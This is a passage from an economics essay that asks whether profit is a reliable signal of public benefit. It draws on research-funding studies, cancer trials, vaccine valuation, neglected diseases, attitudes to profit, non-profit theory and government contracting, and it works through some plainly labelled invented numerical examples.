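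Humanitarian projects can also go badly wrong. From the 1970s UNICEF and the government of Bangladesh promoted shallow wells so that families could avoid drinking germ-filled pond water. Standard water tests at the time did not cover arsenic. In the 1990s scientists found that many of the wells drew up natural arsenic, which had exposed tens of millions of people to a slow poison. The wells' promoters had no profits to protect, but they failed to look for a side effect, much as Midgley had with his refrigerant.

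### The internet and GPS

The US Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, paid for the ARPANET, a computer network that began running in 1969 and grew into the internet. ARPA mainly wanted researchers to be able to share scarce computers. Paul Baran's separate work at the RAND Corporation aimed to design a network that could survive a nuclear attack, a goal often wrongly attributed to ARPA. Companies turned the internet into a mass market after the US government lifted the last limits on commercial traffic in 1995.

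The Global Positioning System (GPS) had a more obviously military purpose. The Pentagon began the programme in 1973 to guide weapons and forces. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing 269 people, and President Reagan promised that civil aircraft could use GPS for free. The military still deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000. Ambulances and tractors now use GPS for guidance, and so do bombs.

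People often, and rightly, cite these two systems as evidence that the state can produce inventions that markets would not. No company in 1973 would have launched two dozen satellites to give away a signal. But the systems are weak evidence that military motives are good for the public, because the largest civilian benefits came when governments opened them to people with other aims, many of whom wanted to make money.

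### Why a list of cases cannot settle the question

Suppose companies and public bodies have each produced 1,000 inventions: 30 triumphs, 20 disasters and 950 that hardly anyone remembers. A writer who lists only the public triumphs and the commercial disasters will conclude that public inventions turn out better. Another writer will reach the opposite conclusion by listing only the commercial triumphs and the public disasters. Every case on both lists would be real, but the two groups have identical records.

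Real lists of inventions are skewed because people remember extremes. Taussig noted that inventors' failures and half-successes usually go unnoticed. Dyèvre (2023), in *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth*, mentions lithium-iron batteries and vertical farming, both of which built on American government research. He writes that advocates of state-led innovation celebrate such examples, while many others see them as "cherry-picked".

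Motives are also hard to establish because people often decide what the motive was after they know the result. A successful inventor can describe himself as a benefactor, and critics of a harmful product will search its maker's letters for signs of greed. Historians still disagree about what Fritz Haber wanted from his work on ammonia, even though they can read his letters. If the outcome affects which motive people record, good motives will seem to go with good outcomes even when the two are unrelated.

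A fair test would start with a complete set of projects, chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. Nobody has done this to compare motives, but economists have come closer in comparing public and private funding.

### Does government research pay off?

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied how American productivity changed after the government changed its research budgets. Productivity might rise after a budget increase for another reason, such as Congress raising spending in a recession and the economy then recovering. So they read the records behind large budget changes since the Second World War at five agencies, including the Defense Department, NASA and the National Institutes of Health. There were 218 such changes, according to Clancy in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*. Fieldhouse and Mertens excluded those that politicians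 had made in response to the economy.

After an increase in nondefence research, business productivity began to rise slowly, and the effect became clear after eight to fifteen years. Some of the rise came from roads and schools that states built in the same period, and Fieldhouse and Mertens tried to remove that part from their estimate. The country's stock of nondefence research was worth 3.9% of a year's national income on average, so increasing it by 1% costs about 0.039% of national income. Their central estimate of the remaining benefit implies that this increase raises annual business output by about 0.06%. By this rough calculation, each extra dollar in the stock adds about $1.50 a year to business output.

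Fieldhouse and Mertens's own estimates run from $1.40 to $2.10, or a return of 140 to 210% a year. An earlier version of *The Returns to Government R&D* gave 150 to 300%, so the exact size is uncertain. Comparing these figures with the 38% that Bloom and his colleagues found for company research is also risky, because the 38% covers only what firms learned from one another, while Fieldhouse and Mertens looked at the whole economy.

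Clancy raises two other concerns. The study covers one country over about seventy years, which is not much data for effects that take a decade to appear. Congress may also have spent more when scientists were already close to a breakthrough, which would make the money seem more productive than it was.

Fieldhouse and Mertens found little evidence that defence research led to a lasting rise in productivity within fifteen years. This matters for the question of motive because the same government paid for both kinds of research and sought a profit from neither. Secrecy may explain part of the difference. In the survey that Sauermann and Cohen used, scientists funded by the Defense Department or NASA applied for about half as many patents as otherwise similar colleagues. More of the defence money also went to developing particular products, and less to basic science.

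Fifteen years may be too short, though. The ARPANET began 26 years before the internet fully opened to business, and GPS began 27 years before civilians got an accurate signal. Clancy also describes a study of several rich countries in which Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen found that defence research did raise productivity in the industries that received it, though by less than Fieldhouse and Mertens found for nondefence research. Productivity figures don't measure national security or the deaths that weapons cause.

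### Comparing public and private research directly

Dyèvre measured the effects of public and private research on firms in the same way. He matched 3.1 million patents to nearly 10,000 companies listed on North American stock exchanges between 1950 and 2020. He judged which government research was relevant to a firm by how much the firm's patents overlapped with each federal agency's. A solar-panel maker, for instance, has more to learn from the Department of Energy than from the National Institutes of Health.

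His first method used changes in agency budgets caused by wars, the space race and the 1973 oil shock, which had little to do with any one firm's performance. When the public research relevant to a firm rose by 1%, its productivity rose by about 0.025%. Clancy's rough calculation suggests this is a large effect, because government research is a minority of all research and productivity normally grows by less than 2% a year.

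The second method relied on chance in patent approval. Some examiners approve many more applications than others, and applicants cannot choose their examiner, so chance affects how many patented inventions, public or private, there are in a firm's field. Dyèvre used this variation to compare public and private research, and found that public research raised other firms' productivity two to three times as much, with small firms gaining the most.

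The size of the effects is less certain than the comparison between public and private research. Dyèvre's January 2024 draft put the effect of a 1% fall in public research spillovers at 0.17% of productivity growth, and the June draft put it at 0.03 to 0.08%. Both drafts found that public research spillovers had a much larger effect than private ones. The data leave out unlisted companies, which are usually much smaller than listed ones.

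Public research probably spreads further because it is a different kind of research. Patents from government-funded work were more than twice as likely as other patents to draw on scientific papers, and they more often opened new fields. No one can easily keep the benefits of such work to themselves, so companies do less of it. Many of the resulting products still come from companies. Dyèvre cites a finding that an extra $10 million from the National Institutes of Health led to 1.4 more patents in the area of medicine it was meant for, and 2.2 more in other areas.

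### Cancer trials

Drug companies have a reason to avoid treatments that take a long time to test. They usually file for a patent before they begin trials, and the patent lasts twenty years. If the trials take three years, the company has up to seventeen years to sell the drug without competition, compared with up to eight if they take twelve. Trials for advanced cancer are short because researchers soon learn whether a drug has extended patients' lives. Drugs that prevent cancer or treat it early can take a decade or more to test.

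Budish, Roin and Williams found in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* that private research tends to favour shorter projects. As Williams explains in Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds*, drugs that are quick to test get more investment than slow ones. The pattern was weaker in publicly funded trials. It could also have had a cause other than trial length, such as early cancers being harder to treat, so Budish and colleagues looked at blood cancers, where doctors can often judge a treatment from blood or bone marrow without waiting to see how long patients live. For these cancers, companies were much less reluctant to study patients with long life expectancies.

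*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* disputes this. It reports that companies mainly sponsor trials for breast, lung, prostate and bowel cancer, and that survival is high for three of these even at stage III. About 72% of patients with stage III breast cancer are alive five years after diagnosis, compared with 20% for stomach cancer. But breast and prostate cancer are also very common in rich countries, so companies can expect large sales. Budish and colleagues compared patients at different stages of the same disease, which better isolates the effect of a long trial.

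Companies also have little reason to find out whether patients could take less of a drug, because that finding would reduce their sales. *Independent cancer research in low- and middle-income countries* gives the example of the SONIA trial for a common type of advanced breast cancer. Patients who received expensive drugs called CDK4/6 inhibitors as their second treatment did as well as those who started on them, as measured by how long the cancer took to progress. Waiting greatly reduced the cost.

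### Funders, projects and motives

None of these studies isolates the effect of motive, which would require giving the same project, budget and rules to people who wanted different things. Public funders choose more basic science than companies do, publish more of it and can wait longer for results. If their research spreads further, any of those differences could be the reason.

Motives are also mixed within each group. Dyèvre counts research as public if the government paid for it, whoever did the work. At the height of the Cold War, businesses did most of the research that the US government funded, and they presumably hoped to profit from it. Many company scientists, meanwhile, care more about working on a good problem than about their employer's profits.

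In the cancer trials, the patent rules may matter more than the profit motive. A charity that had to recover its costs from drug sales within the same twenty-year patent term would also find it hard to pay for a twelve-year trial. As remedies, Budish and colleagues consider letting companies use earlier signs of success than survival, subsidising long trials, and changing how patents work. All three would make long projects more attractive even to companies motivated only by profit.

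## Does a larger profit signal a larger public benefit?

A high profit often means that customers value a product far more than it costs to make. But a company can also earn more by keeping a larger share of the same benefit, or by leaving other people to bear more of the costs. Patent terms, subsidies and liability rules change which projects are profitable, so they affect how much anyone can infer from a high profit.

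The identity S = p + u − h makes this more exact. Statisticians use covariance to measure whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. It is positive if both are usually above average at the same time, and negative if one is usually high when the other is low. Covariances add up in the same way as the quantities themselves, so across any group of technologies:

Cov(p, S) = Cov(p, p + u − h) = Var(p) + Cov(p, u) − Cov(p, h)

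Var(p), the variance of profit, appears because the maker's profit is part of S, and it is positive whenever profits differ. Profit is therefore a good guide if more profitable technologies tend to bring other people more benefit without doing much more harm. It is a misleading guide if each extra £1 of profit tends to come with more than £1 of extra harm and lost benefit to others.

The share of a technology's total benefit that its maker keeps varies a lot between industries, so an extra £1 of profit doesn't signal a fixed amount of extra benefit. If every maker kept a tenth and did no harm, the benefit to everyone else (u) would always be nine times the maker's profit (p), and an extra £1 of profit would signal £10 of extra total benefit. Companies can also raise their share without improving anything. A firm that buys its only rival and raises its prices may earn £1 million more, but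 its customers lose at least that much.

### Three invented technologies

Suppose three firms each have one new technology. A is a crop-breeding method that rivals can copy immediately, B is an electric scooter, and C is a cheap solvent that leaks into groundwater. The figures, in millions of pounds, are invented.

| Technology | Profit (p) | Others' gain (u) | Harm (h) | Net effect (S) | Profit after paying for 80% of the harm |
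|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, crop breeding | 2 | 98 | 5 | 95 | −2 |
| B, scooter | 10 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 6 |
| C, solvent | 15 | 10 | 60 | −35 | −33 |

Ranking the three technologies by profit reverses their ranking by net effect. Var(p) is 28.7, Cov(p, u) is −202 and Cov(p, h) is 110, so Cov(p, S) is 28.7 − 202 − 110, or about −283. Dividing this by Var(p), each extra £1 of profit is associated with a net effect almost £10 lower. Yet the three technologies have a combined net benefit of £85 million, so a group of profitable technologies can benefit the public even when the most profitable one has the worst effect.

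### Charging for harm can stop good technologies

Making firms pay for the harm they do is the obvious remedy, but it can reduce the total net effect. If a court charges each maker 80% of the harm, the solvent's maker would lose £33 million and the crop breeder £2 million, so both give up their products. Only the scooter is left, and the total net effect falls from £85 million to £25 million.

The charge goes wrong because the crop breeder pays for most of the harm but receives only 2% of the benefit. In general, suppose a maker pays a share *c* of the harm and receives a share *r* of what others gain. It will go ahead if:

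p + *r*u − *c*h > 0

If *r* and *c* are both 1, the left-hand side is S, and the maker goes ahead only with technologies that are good on balance. If *c* is 1 and *r* is 0, the maker goes ahead only if its profit is greater than the harm. It then drops every technology whose harm is greater than the maker's profit but smaller than the total benefit. Many technologies could fall into that range, since Nordhaus estimates that innovators on average keep only about 2% of an innovation's value as extra profit. Lee criticizes patents for the reverse problem, rewarding benefits without charging for harms.

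Paying each maker 10% of what others gain, as well as charging it for 80% of the harm, would fix the problem in the example. The crop breeder would make £7.8 million and the scooter firm £8 million, while the solvent maker would still lose £32 million. The total net effect would rise to £120 million.

A charge reduces a maker's profit less if the maker can raise its price, as the pump firm did, or reduce the harm cheaply. The crop breeder cannot raise its price because its rivals would undercut it. But it would still make a profit if it could prevent all £5 million of harm by spending £1 million.

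### Hidden giants

Rewarding makers for other people's gains requires a way to measure those gains. In *Efficient Industrial Policy for Innovation*, Martin, Thomas and colleagues (2021) tried to measure one part of u, the knowledge that later inventors use. They studied about 15 million inventions whose first patent applications were filed between 2005 and 2014.

Martin and his coauthors first estimated what each patent was worth to its owner. For companies listed on American stock exchanges, earlier researchers had measured how much the share price moved in the three days around the grant of a patent. Those companies held only 3.4% of the patents, so Martin's team predicted the value of the rest from features such as the technology and the number of countries involved.

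They then used citations to trace the value of the knowledge. A patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, and they assumed that half of an invention's value comes from that earlier work. If an invention is worth $10 million and cites five patents, each of the five gets credit for $1 million. The total value V of invention *i* is its private value PV plus its credit from every later invention *j* that cites it:

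V*ᵢ* = PV*ᵢ* + σ Σ*ⱼ* V*ⱼ*/N*ⱼ*

Here N*ⱼ* is the number of patents that *j* cites, and σ is the assumed half. Because V*ⱼ* includes *j*'s own credit from still later inventions, some credit passes back along the whole chain. Google's original method of ranking web pages used links in much the same way.

A "hidden giant" is an invention that ranks higher by the value of its spillovers than by the number of patents citing it. For instance, only one later patent might cite it, but that patent might be extremely valuable. Hidden giants accounted for about 56% of all spillover value, and universities held a disproportionately large share of them. A government that rewarded inventors by counting citations would therefore miss much of the benefit.

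A hidden giant was not necessarily worth more to others than to its owner. Across all the inventions, the average private value was about $6.9 million in 1982 prices, ten times the average spillover of $0.7 million. Martin and colleagues counted only knowledge that passed through patent citations by the end of 2014, which may explain why their result seems to conflict with Bloom and colleagues' finding that research earns society much more than it earns the firm. The figure of one-half is also a guess. Raising it to three-quarters makes the spillovers about 50% larger but hardly changes which inventions rank highest.

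Fields with high private values, such as pharmaceuticals, generally had high spillovers too. This suggests that Cov(p, u) is positive between fields, at least for knowledge. But some of that pattern comes from the method, which measures the value of spillovers by the private value of later patents, often in the same field. The method also leaves out consumer surplus and all harms.

A reward works best where a little money leads to many more inventions. Martin and his coauthors estimated that subsidies for wireless technology, clean energy, AI and robotics would return more than 40%, compared with about 15% for civil engineering and machine tools. Pharmaceuticals had some of the largest spillovers per invention but ranked below twenty other fields in return on subsidies, partly because new drugs cost a lot to develop.

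Governments also have little reason to pay for benefits that go abroad. Germany and France keep at most 15% of the value of knowledge spillovers from their inventions. Martin and Verhoeven (2022) found that the worldwide return from spillovers of research in Britain was more than ten times the return within the country.

### How profit steers research

In the 2010s Americans spent about $30 billion a year on dietary supplements and about $10 billion on antibiotics. Acemoglu uses this comparison to argue that the market may be good at producing inventions but produce the wrong mix of them. His model has a fixed number of scientists, who can work on either of two technologies that can partly replace each other, such as fossil fuels and solar power. Each scientist chooses the technology that offers the larger profit from a new invention.

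That profit depends on how much of the product people will buy and on the markup, which is how far the price exceeds the cost of making it. Harm to outsiders doesn't affect it, because nobody pays for that harm. A planner who could move scientists between the two technologies would take into account both the harm and everything users gain from an invention. The scientist cares only about the part of that gain that becomes profit.

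Let *n* be how advanced technology 2 is relative to technology 1. Dividing the planner's choice of *n* by the market's gives:

*n*(planner)/*n*(market) = [ (*m*₁/*m*₂) × (1 − τ₂)/(1 − τ₁) ]^(σ/(1 − δσ))

Here *m* is the share of each £1 of sales left after production costs, τ is the share of an advance's value that harm to others cancels out, σ measures how easily one technology's workers can replace the other's, and δ measures how much past progress in a technology makes further progress easier. If technology 2 has the higher markup or does more harm, the ratio is below 1, and the market puts too much research into technology 2.

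For automation, Acemoglu assumes equal markups and estimates that harm to workers cancels 7% of the value. He bases that figure on the number of jobs that robots replace and the roughly 15% drop in wages that people suffer after losing a job. With σ at 1.69 and δ at 0.23, the exponent is about 2.8, and 0.93 to the power of 2.8 is about 0.82. A 7% harm therefore justifies reducing the ratio of automation to other technology by 18%. The reduction is larger than the harm because scientists respond strongly to small differences in profit and their past work attracts more research.

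| Comparison | Source of the distortion | Best ratio as a share of the market's | Estimated loss of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation and other technology | Workers' lost wages | 0.79 to 0.82 | About 1% |
| Curing disease and preventing it | Markups of 170% on cures and 46% on prevention | 0.43 to 0.45 | 5 to 6% of health care consumption |
| Fossil-fuel and clean technology | Climate damage within the United States | 0.44 to 0.57 | 2 to 3% |

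Companies selling cures keep about 63p of each £1 of sales after production costs, while those selling prevention keep about 32p. One cancer drug, Yervoy, cost $120,000 for four doses and extended life by about four months. According to *Online Appendices for Distorted Innovation*, there are about 16 patents for cures for every patent for prevention. On these estimates, the best ratio of cure to prevention patents would be about seven to one.

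The energy figures include only the $26 of damage that a tonne of carbon dioxide does to the United States. If the planner counted the $185 of damage it does worldwide, the planner would stop nearly all research on fossil fuels. Acemoglu also argues that a carbon tax would not be enough and that governments should support clean research too, because decades of work on fossil fuels have made further progress there easier.

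### How far to trust these estimates

Acemoglu says readers should treat the results with "ample caution" because both the harms and the markups are uncertain. Small changes in method also change the results considerably. The ratio for automation rises from 0.82 to 0.91 if only half of workers lose wages in the way he assumes, and falls to 0.34 in a version limited to richer countries.

The health figures look the weakest to me because the prevention group includes ordinary health care providers as well as vaccine makers. A clinic's markup is a poor measure of the profit from inventing a vaccine. As a check, he compared 71 treatments directly and found that prevention gave about 60% more healthy life per dollar. This supports the direction of the result, though not its exact size.

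The model also leaves out fashions among researchers, effects on inequality, and the possibility that everyone gets stuck with an inferior technology.

### Would governments steer any better?

Even if markets misdirect research, governments may do worse. The science writer Matt Ridley argues that innovation proceeds by many small steps, and that governments hamper it when they try to direct it. Acemoglu cites research showing that recent Chinese industrial policy did not make firms more productive, and that pressure from above distorted what Chinese academics studied. Interest groups have also often used the state to block technologies that threatened their income.

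He partly agrees, and thinks companies and scientists are best placed to try new methods. But he argues that a government can correct a measurable distortion without knowing which invention will succeed. For example, it can put a price on carbon without choosing between wind and nuclear power. Policies that made vaccines more profitable worked the same way. In 1991 American health officials recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, began covering the full cost of flu vaccines. After these changes and a 1986 law protecting vaccine makers from lawsuits, companies were about two and a half times as likely to start clinical trials of the affected vaccines.

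This argument is strongest for climate change, where scientists know the harm and economists have estimated its cost. It helps much less with a new product whose harm nobody has measured, like leaded petrol in 1923, or even suspected, like CFCs in 1928.

### What was a COVID-19 vaccine worth?

COVID-19 vaccines sold for far less than their estimated benefit to the public. In early 2021 governments paid $6 to $40 for a full course. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) assumed that the pandemic was costing the world $1 trillion a month in lost output, health and education. It estimated that factories able to make three billion courses a year would prevent $17.4 trillion of these losses over two years, or about $5,800 for each course of yearly capacity.

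That comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a factory makes more than one year's output in two years. The model's target of vaccinating 70% of the world would take about 5.5 billion courses, so each course would be worth a little over $3,000, which is still about eighty times the highest price.

For a company deciding whether to build another factory, the benefit of extra capacity matters more than the average benefit. Castillo and colleagues estimated that capacity for another billion courses a year would provide a benefit of $576 to $989 per course. This was below the average because existing factories would already have supplied many of the people who most needed protection, but it was still at least fourteen times the price.

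Athey, Castillo and colleagues explain in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (2022) that political and social pressure kept prices down. Higher prices would not have solved the whole problem, because a company paid per course of vaccine earns the same whether it delivers in a month or a year. It can therefore save money by building a smaller factory and making customers wait. At $1 trillion a month, ending the pandemic three months sooner would be worth $3 trillion.

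They recommend that governments pay for factory capacity as well as doses, and share the risk of building factories before trials finish. The United States spent $18 billion on six possible vaccines, and a model they cite suggests it should have funded 27 and spent more than three times as much.

These estimates rest on an early belief that vaccinating 70% of people would end the pandemic, which new variants proved wrong. But even a tenth of the estimated $3,000 would have been far above the price. Pfizer and Moderna earned billions of dollars from their vaccines, so profit did signal that the vaccines were useful, but it greatly understated how useful they were.

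Vaccine makers' profits would still have fallen short of the public benefit if they had charged people whatever they were willing to pay. In *Social v market value*, Costa-Font, Rudisill and colleagues found that people in four rich countries would have paid $100 to $200 for a COVID-19 vaccine in July 2020. NBER's *Misperceiving the Mortality Reduction Benefits of COVID-19 Vaccines* describes a later American survey in which people valued a first dose at about 2% of what standard estimates of the value of saving lives would imply. Buyers may underestimate their own risk, and they have little reason to pay to protect strangers.

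### Diseases of people who cannot pay

Profit is an even worse guide when the people who need a product are poor. Suppose 100,000 people have a fatal parasite and can each pay $5 for a cure, while 100,000 others would each pay $500 to treat baldness. The cure would bring in $500,000 and the baldness treatment $50 million, so a company would choose to develop the baldness treatment.

Drug research seems to follow this pattern. Lichtenberg (2005) found more new drugs for diseases that cause more illness and death in developed countries, but no such relationship for developing countries. He thought the most plausible reason was that companies had little or no incentive to develop drugs for diseases that mainly affect the poor. Project Syndicate's *Tuberculosis or Hair Loss* (2008) calls it "too easy" to blame the companies, since they have to recover their costs from sales.

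Crop research has a similar bias. Breeders mostly develop seeds that resist the pests of rich countries. Acemoglu cites one study's estimate that world farm output could be 58% higher if breeders focused more on conditions in poorer countries.

Governments and charities fill part of the gap in medicine. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) reports that spending on research into neglected diseases was $4.17 billion in 2023, nearly $650 million below its 2018 peak, and that governments provided 63% of it, their lowest share on record. An early estimate in Policy Cures Research's *Neglected Disease Research and Development* (2024) suggests that each $1 of such research returns more than $100. That estimate comes from an organisation that argues for more spending, but even a much smaller return would justify more research.

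The mismatch between research and disease has shrunk since 1999, according to Georgia Tech's *Study Reveals Risk of Widening Divide in Global Health Research* (2025). But this happened mostly by accident, and cuts to American funding could reverse it.

Neglected diseases also show a problem with measuring S in money. If u is what people would pay for a cure, it will be small for patients who have almost nothing, and the baldness treatment may seem to do more good. Counting years of healthy life instead would put the cure for the parasite far ahead. Whether profit is a misleading sign of public benefit therefore depends partly on whether a benefit should count for less because the recipient is poor, and there seems to be little reason why it should.

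### Baumol on the rules of the game

The economist William Baumol argued in *Entrepreneurship: Productive, Unproductive, and Destructive* (1990) that societies differ less in how many enterprising people they have than in what those people do. He defined entrepreneurs as people who find ingenious ways to increase their own wealth, power and prestige. Whether they build factories, sue their rivals or raise private armies depends on which of these is most rewarding under the rules of their society.

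Suppose a medieval baron spends £40 on weapons and uses them to take £100 of grain from a neighbour. His profit is £60, nobody else gains, and the neighbour loses £100, so S is £60 − £100 = −£40. Where robbery is the best way to get rich, Cov(p, h) is high. If a king hangs robbers and protects merchants, the baron may make more money by building a watermill.

Baumol took his evidence from history. In ancient Rome, respectable people could grow rich from land, moneylending and politics, but trade and industry carried little prestige. He retells a Roman story, probably a legend, about a man who showed the emperor Tiberius unbreakable glass. When the man said that no one else knew how to make it, Tiberius had him beheaded so that gold would not lose its value. In imperial China, ambitious people studied for the civil service examinations, because official posts brought wealth and standing, while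 the state could seize a merchant's property.

Baumol's examples cannot show how much the rules mattered, because he chose them to illustrate his argument and these societies also differed in other ways. But his account fits the cotton gin, which made planters rich and harmed enslaved people because the law allowed slavery.

Bad rules can be hard to change because people who profit from them can spend those profits defending them. For example, American slaveholders went to war to preserve slavery, and the Ethyl Corporation, which sold a lead additive for gasoline, went to court to fight federal limits on lead in gasoline.

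## Is distrust of profit-seekers a bias or a sound rule of thumb?

Where the law rewards harmful businesses, as it did under slavery, people have good reason to distrust anyone who seeks a profit. But many people distrust profit-seekers without considering the rules businesses work under. Bhattacharjee, Dana and Baron (2017) ran seven studies with American participants for *Anti-Profit Beliefs* and concluded that people see profit as necessarily in conflict with the good of society.

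### Seven studies of attitudes to profit

In the first study, participants rated companies from the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms. An early version, described in Bet On It's *The Psychology of People Against Profit*, used 40 companies. People guessed how profitable each one was and rated its value to society from 1 ("It would be better if it did not exist") to 5 ("It is important and useful"). The more profit they thought a company made, the less they valued it, with a correlation of −0.62 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship). The correlation with companies' actual profits was almost as strong (−0.57), so people had a fair idea of which companies made money. For whole industries, the correlation was −0.67.

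These correlations use each company's average rating, which hides disagreement between people. Individually, 66% of participants tended to rate profitable companies lower, and 30% tended to rate them higher. For industries, the split was 91% to 9%.

Another study described the same organisation to everyone but called it "for-profit" for some people and "non-profit" for others. The early version had five such organisations, including one that sold donated blood plasma to hospitals and one that made small loans to poor people at high interest. Jarrett (2017) reports in *We have an ingrained anti-profit bias* that people expected more harm and less benefit from the organisation when it was labelled for-profit.

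Participants also imagined running a company themselves, and most thought that worse business practices would increase its profits, according to Rotterdam School of Management's *Why people distrust companies that make profit* (2018).

In the last three studies, the researchers tried to change people's minds by reminding some participants that customers can choose between competing firms, that a bad reputation costs a firm sales, or that profits show firms what people want more of. These reminders made them less negative about profit. Other participants were asked to assume that customers had few choices and knew nothing about firms' reputations, and they gave much the same answers as people who received no prompt. This suggests that people picture a market without competition or reputation unless they are reminded of both.

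People may distrust profit-seekers partly because they misunderstand trade itself. In *Psychological Underpinnings of Zero-Sum Thinking*, Johnson, Zhang and Keil asked people to read about simple exchanges and judge whether each side ended up better off. Participants often denied that both sides had gained, even though both had agreed to the exchange.

Distrust of profit-seekers can cost charities money. Tuck School of Business' *Loving Capitalism, Hating Profit* describes how Dan Pallotta's for-profit company raised $305 million for charities in nine years by running fundraising events. After the press reported his $394,500 salary, the charities dropped him and the company closed. One breast cancer charity then ran its own walks, and its revenue fell by $60 million. This is largely Pallotta's own account, and the charity's revenue may have fallen for other reasons too.

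### Is the public wrong?

Profit does not have to come at other people's expense. The pump maker in the earlier example made a profit and left other people better off overall. But it is harder to show that people misjudge which companies do the most good.

Bhattacharjee and his colleagues compared the public's ratings with expert assessments of the same firms. The more profitable firms did better with the experts and worse with the public. Jarrett mentions environmental responsibility and corporate philanthropy as examples of how these companies contribute more. Those are a small part of a company's net social effect. They leave out any harm nobody has noticed yet and most of what customers gain beyond the price. In the 1930s, for example, a seller of leaded petrol might have scored well for its donations and factory safety.

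Expert ratings can also be poor guides to the harms they do cover. KLD, a research firm whose ratings investors and academics have widely used, lists environmental "strengths" and "concerns" for each company. Companies with more concerns later polluted slightly more, but the strengths did not predict pollution or breaches of the rules. Even a reliable link between profit and good ratings would not show that good conduct raises profits, because rich companies can afford to give more away. When researchers accounted for research and development spending, one apparent link between good ratings and later profits disappeared.

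The experiment with labels avoids this problem because it doesn't require measuring a real company's value. But a short description of a lender leaves out a lot, such as how it treats borrowers who fall behind, and the for-profit label might be reasonable evidence about what is missing. People's responses to the reminders about competition are better evidence of bias, because those who had already considered competition and reputation would have had less reason to change their answers.

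In *Profit-Fueled Corporate Cynicism*, Barcellos and Emett (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 1,225 American adults. On average, respondents estimated that about half of all public companies commit financial misreporting and other misconduct every year, which is far above the documented rates. Documented rates include only companies that get caught, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If investigators caught 5% of companies each year and missed four out of five offenders, the true rate would still be only 25%.

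FORRT's *Anti-profit beliefs*, an entry in a database of replications, lists only one attempt to repeat the 2017 studies. That attempt, from 2021, tested the prompts and had mixed results, and one of its groups had only 83 people. Mixed results are common in this kind of research. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, tried to replicate findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About half held up, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. I therefore trust the general finding that Americans are suspicious of profit, which the newer survey supports, more than the finding that a short reminder reduces the suspicion.

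Distrust of profit is also easy to exploit. In experiments by Barcellos and Emett, people became less cynical about a company when it announced a commitment to goals beyond profit. Bhattacharjee told Tuck that companies "can benefit a lot by signaling they don't care about profit". A dishonest company can make such an announcement as easily as an honest one, so anyone who judges companies by their motives needs a sign that is harder to fake.

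### Suppliers who cannot pocket the savings

Non-profit status is one such sign, because it is legally binding. A non-profit can earn a surplus but cannot pay it to the people who control it. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980) that this rule protects people who cannot tell what they are getting for their money, a problem he called contract failure.

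Suppose a donor pays £100 to send food to a famine abroad. A company could send £60 worth of food and give its owners the other £40, and the donor would never find out. The manager of a non-profit could also send too little, but she couldn't legally keep the £40, so she has less reason to do it. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives nursing care as another example of a service that the person paying can't easily observe.

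This argument holds even if non-profit managers are no kinder than company managers. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) showed that even an entirely selfish entrepreneur might give up the right to keep profits and found a non-profit, because donors and customers who fear being cheated will pay more to an organisation that has less to gain from cheating them. Non-profit status is therefore better evidence of a supplier's incentives than of its motive.

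Critics doubt that non-profit status is good evidence even of trustworthiness. A manager who cannot take the surplus as profit can spend it on a comfortable office or a pet project. *Agents Without Principals* points out that a non-profit may become wasteful without shareholders demanding profits, and the waste could cost more than a company's profits would have. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that contract failure applies to donors but not to customers, who at least receive the service themselves. Hansmann replied to an earlier critic that he had always thought the problem much weaker for services that non-profits sell, including nursing home care, than for services that depend on donations.

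*Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (2026) finds that non-profits are not generally more trustworthy, and that it is a mistake to compare only what for-profit and non-profit managers would gain by cheating. A non-profit manager may gain less from cheating but also lose less if she is caught, since she owns no shares that would fall in value.

### When does a contractor cut costs too far?

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, modeled a government's choice between hiring a private contractor to provide a service, such as a prison, and running it with its own employees. The government cannot write everything it wants into a contract. It can specify the number of beds, but it is much harder to specify how well the guards should handle a fight.

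Whoever manages the prison can put effort into two things. Effort *e* on cutting costs saves c(*e*) but also lowers quality by an amount worth b(*e*). Effort *i* on improving quality adds β(*i*) after paying for the improvement. With effort measured in money, the total gain to society is:

c(*e*) − b(*e*) + β(*i*) − *e* − *i*

This is largest when the last £1 of each kind of effort produces exactly £1 of benefit. Writing c′ for the extra saving from a little more effort, and likewise for b′ and β′, the best levels of effort satisfy:

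c′(*e*) − b′(*e*) = 1 and β′(*i*) = 1

A private contractor controls the prison, so he can cut costs without asking anyone. He keeps the whole saving, and the government bears the whole loss of quality. If he wants to be paid for an improvement, though, he has to negotiate with the government, and the model assumes that they split the gain equally. He therefore chooses:

c′(*e*) = 1 and ½β′(*i*) = 1

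Because b′ has dropped out, he cuts costs too much. He also makes too few improvements, since he receives only half of their value.

A government employee needs permission for both kinds of change. If the government could replace him and still use some of his ideas, he can bargain only over the fraction λ of the gain that depends on him, and he gets half of that:

(λ/2)(c′(*e*) − b′(*e*)) = 1 and (λ/2)β′(*i*) = 1

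The employee takes account of the damage from cost-cutting, but he has little reason to work hard at either task.

The better arrangement depends on how much each saving reduces quality. Suppose that *e* thousand pounds of effort saves 20√*e* thousand pounds, and that the government cannot do without this employee, so λ is 1. The table shows society's net gain from cost-cutting, in thousands of pounds, leaving out quality improvements.

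| Quality lost for each £1 saved | Best possible | Private contractor | Government employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10p | 81 | 80 | 61 |
| 75p | 6 | −50 | 5 |

In both rows, the contractor spends £100,000 worth of effort to save £200,000. In the first row, this costs £20,000 in lost quality, and the result is nearly ideal. In the second, it costs £150,000, so society ends up £50,000 worse off while the contractor is £100,000 better off.

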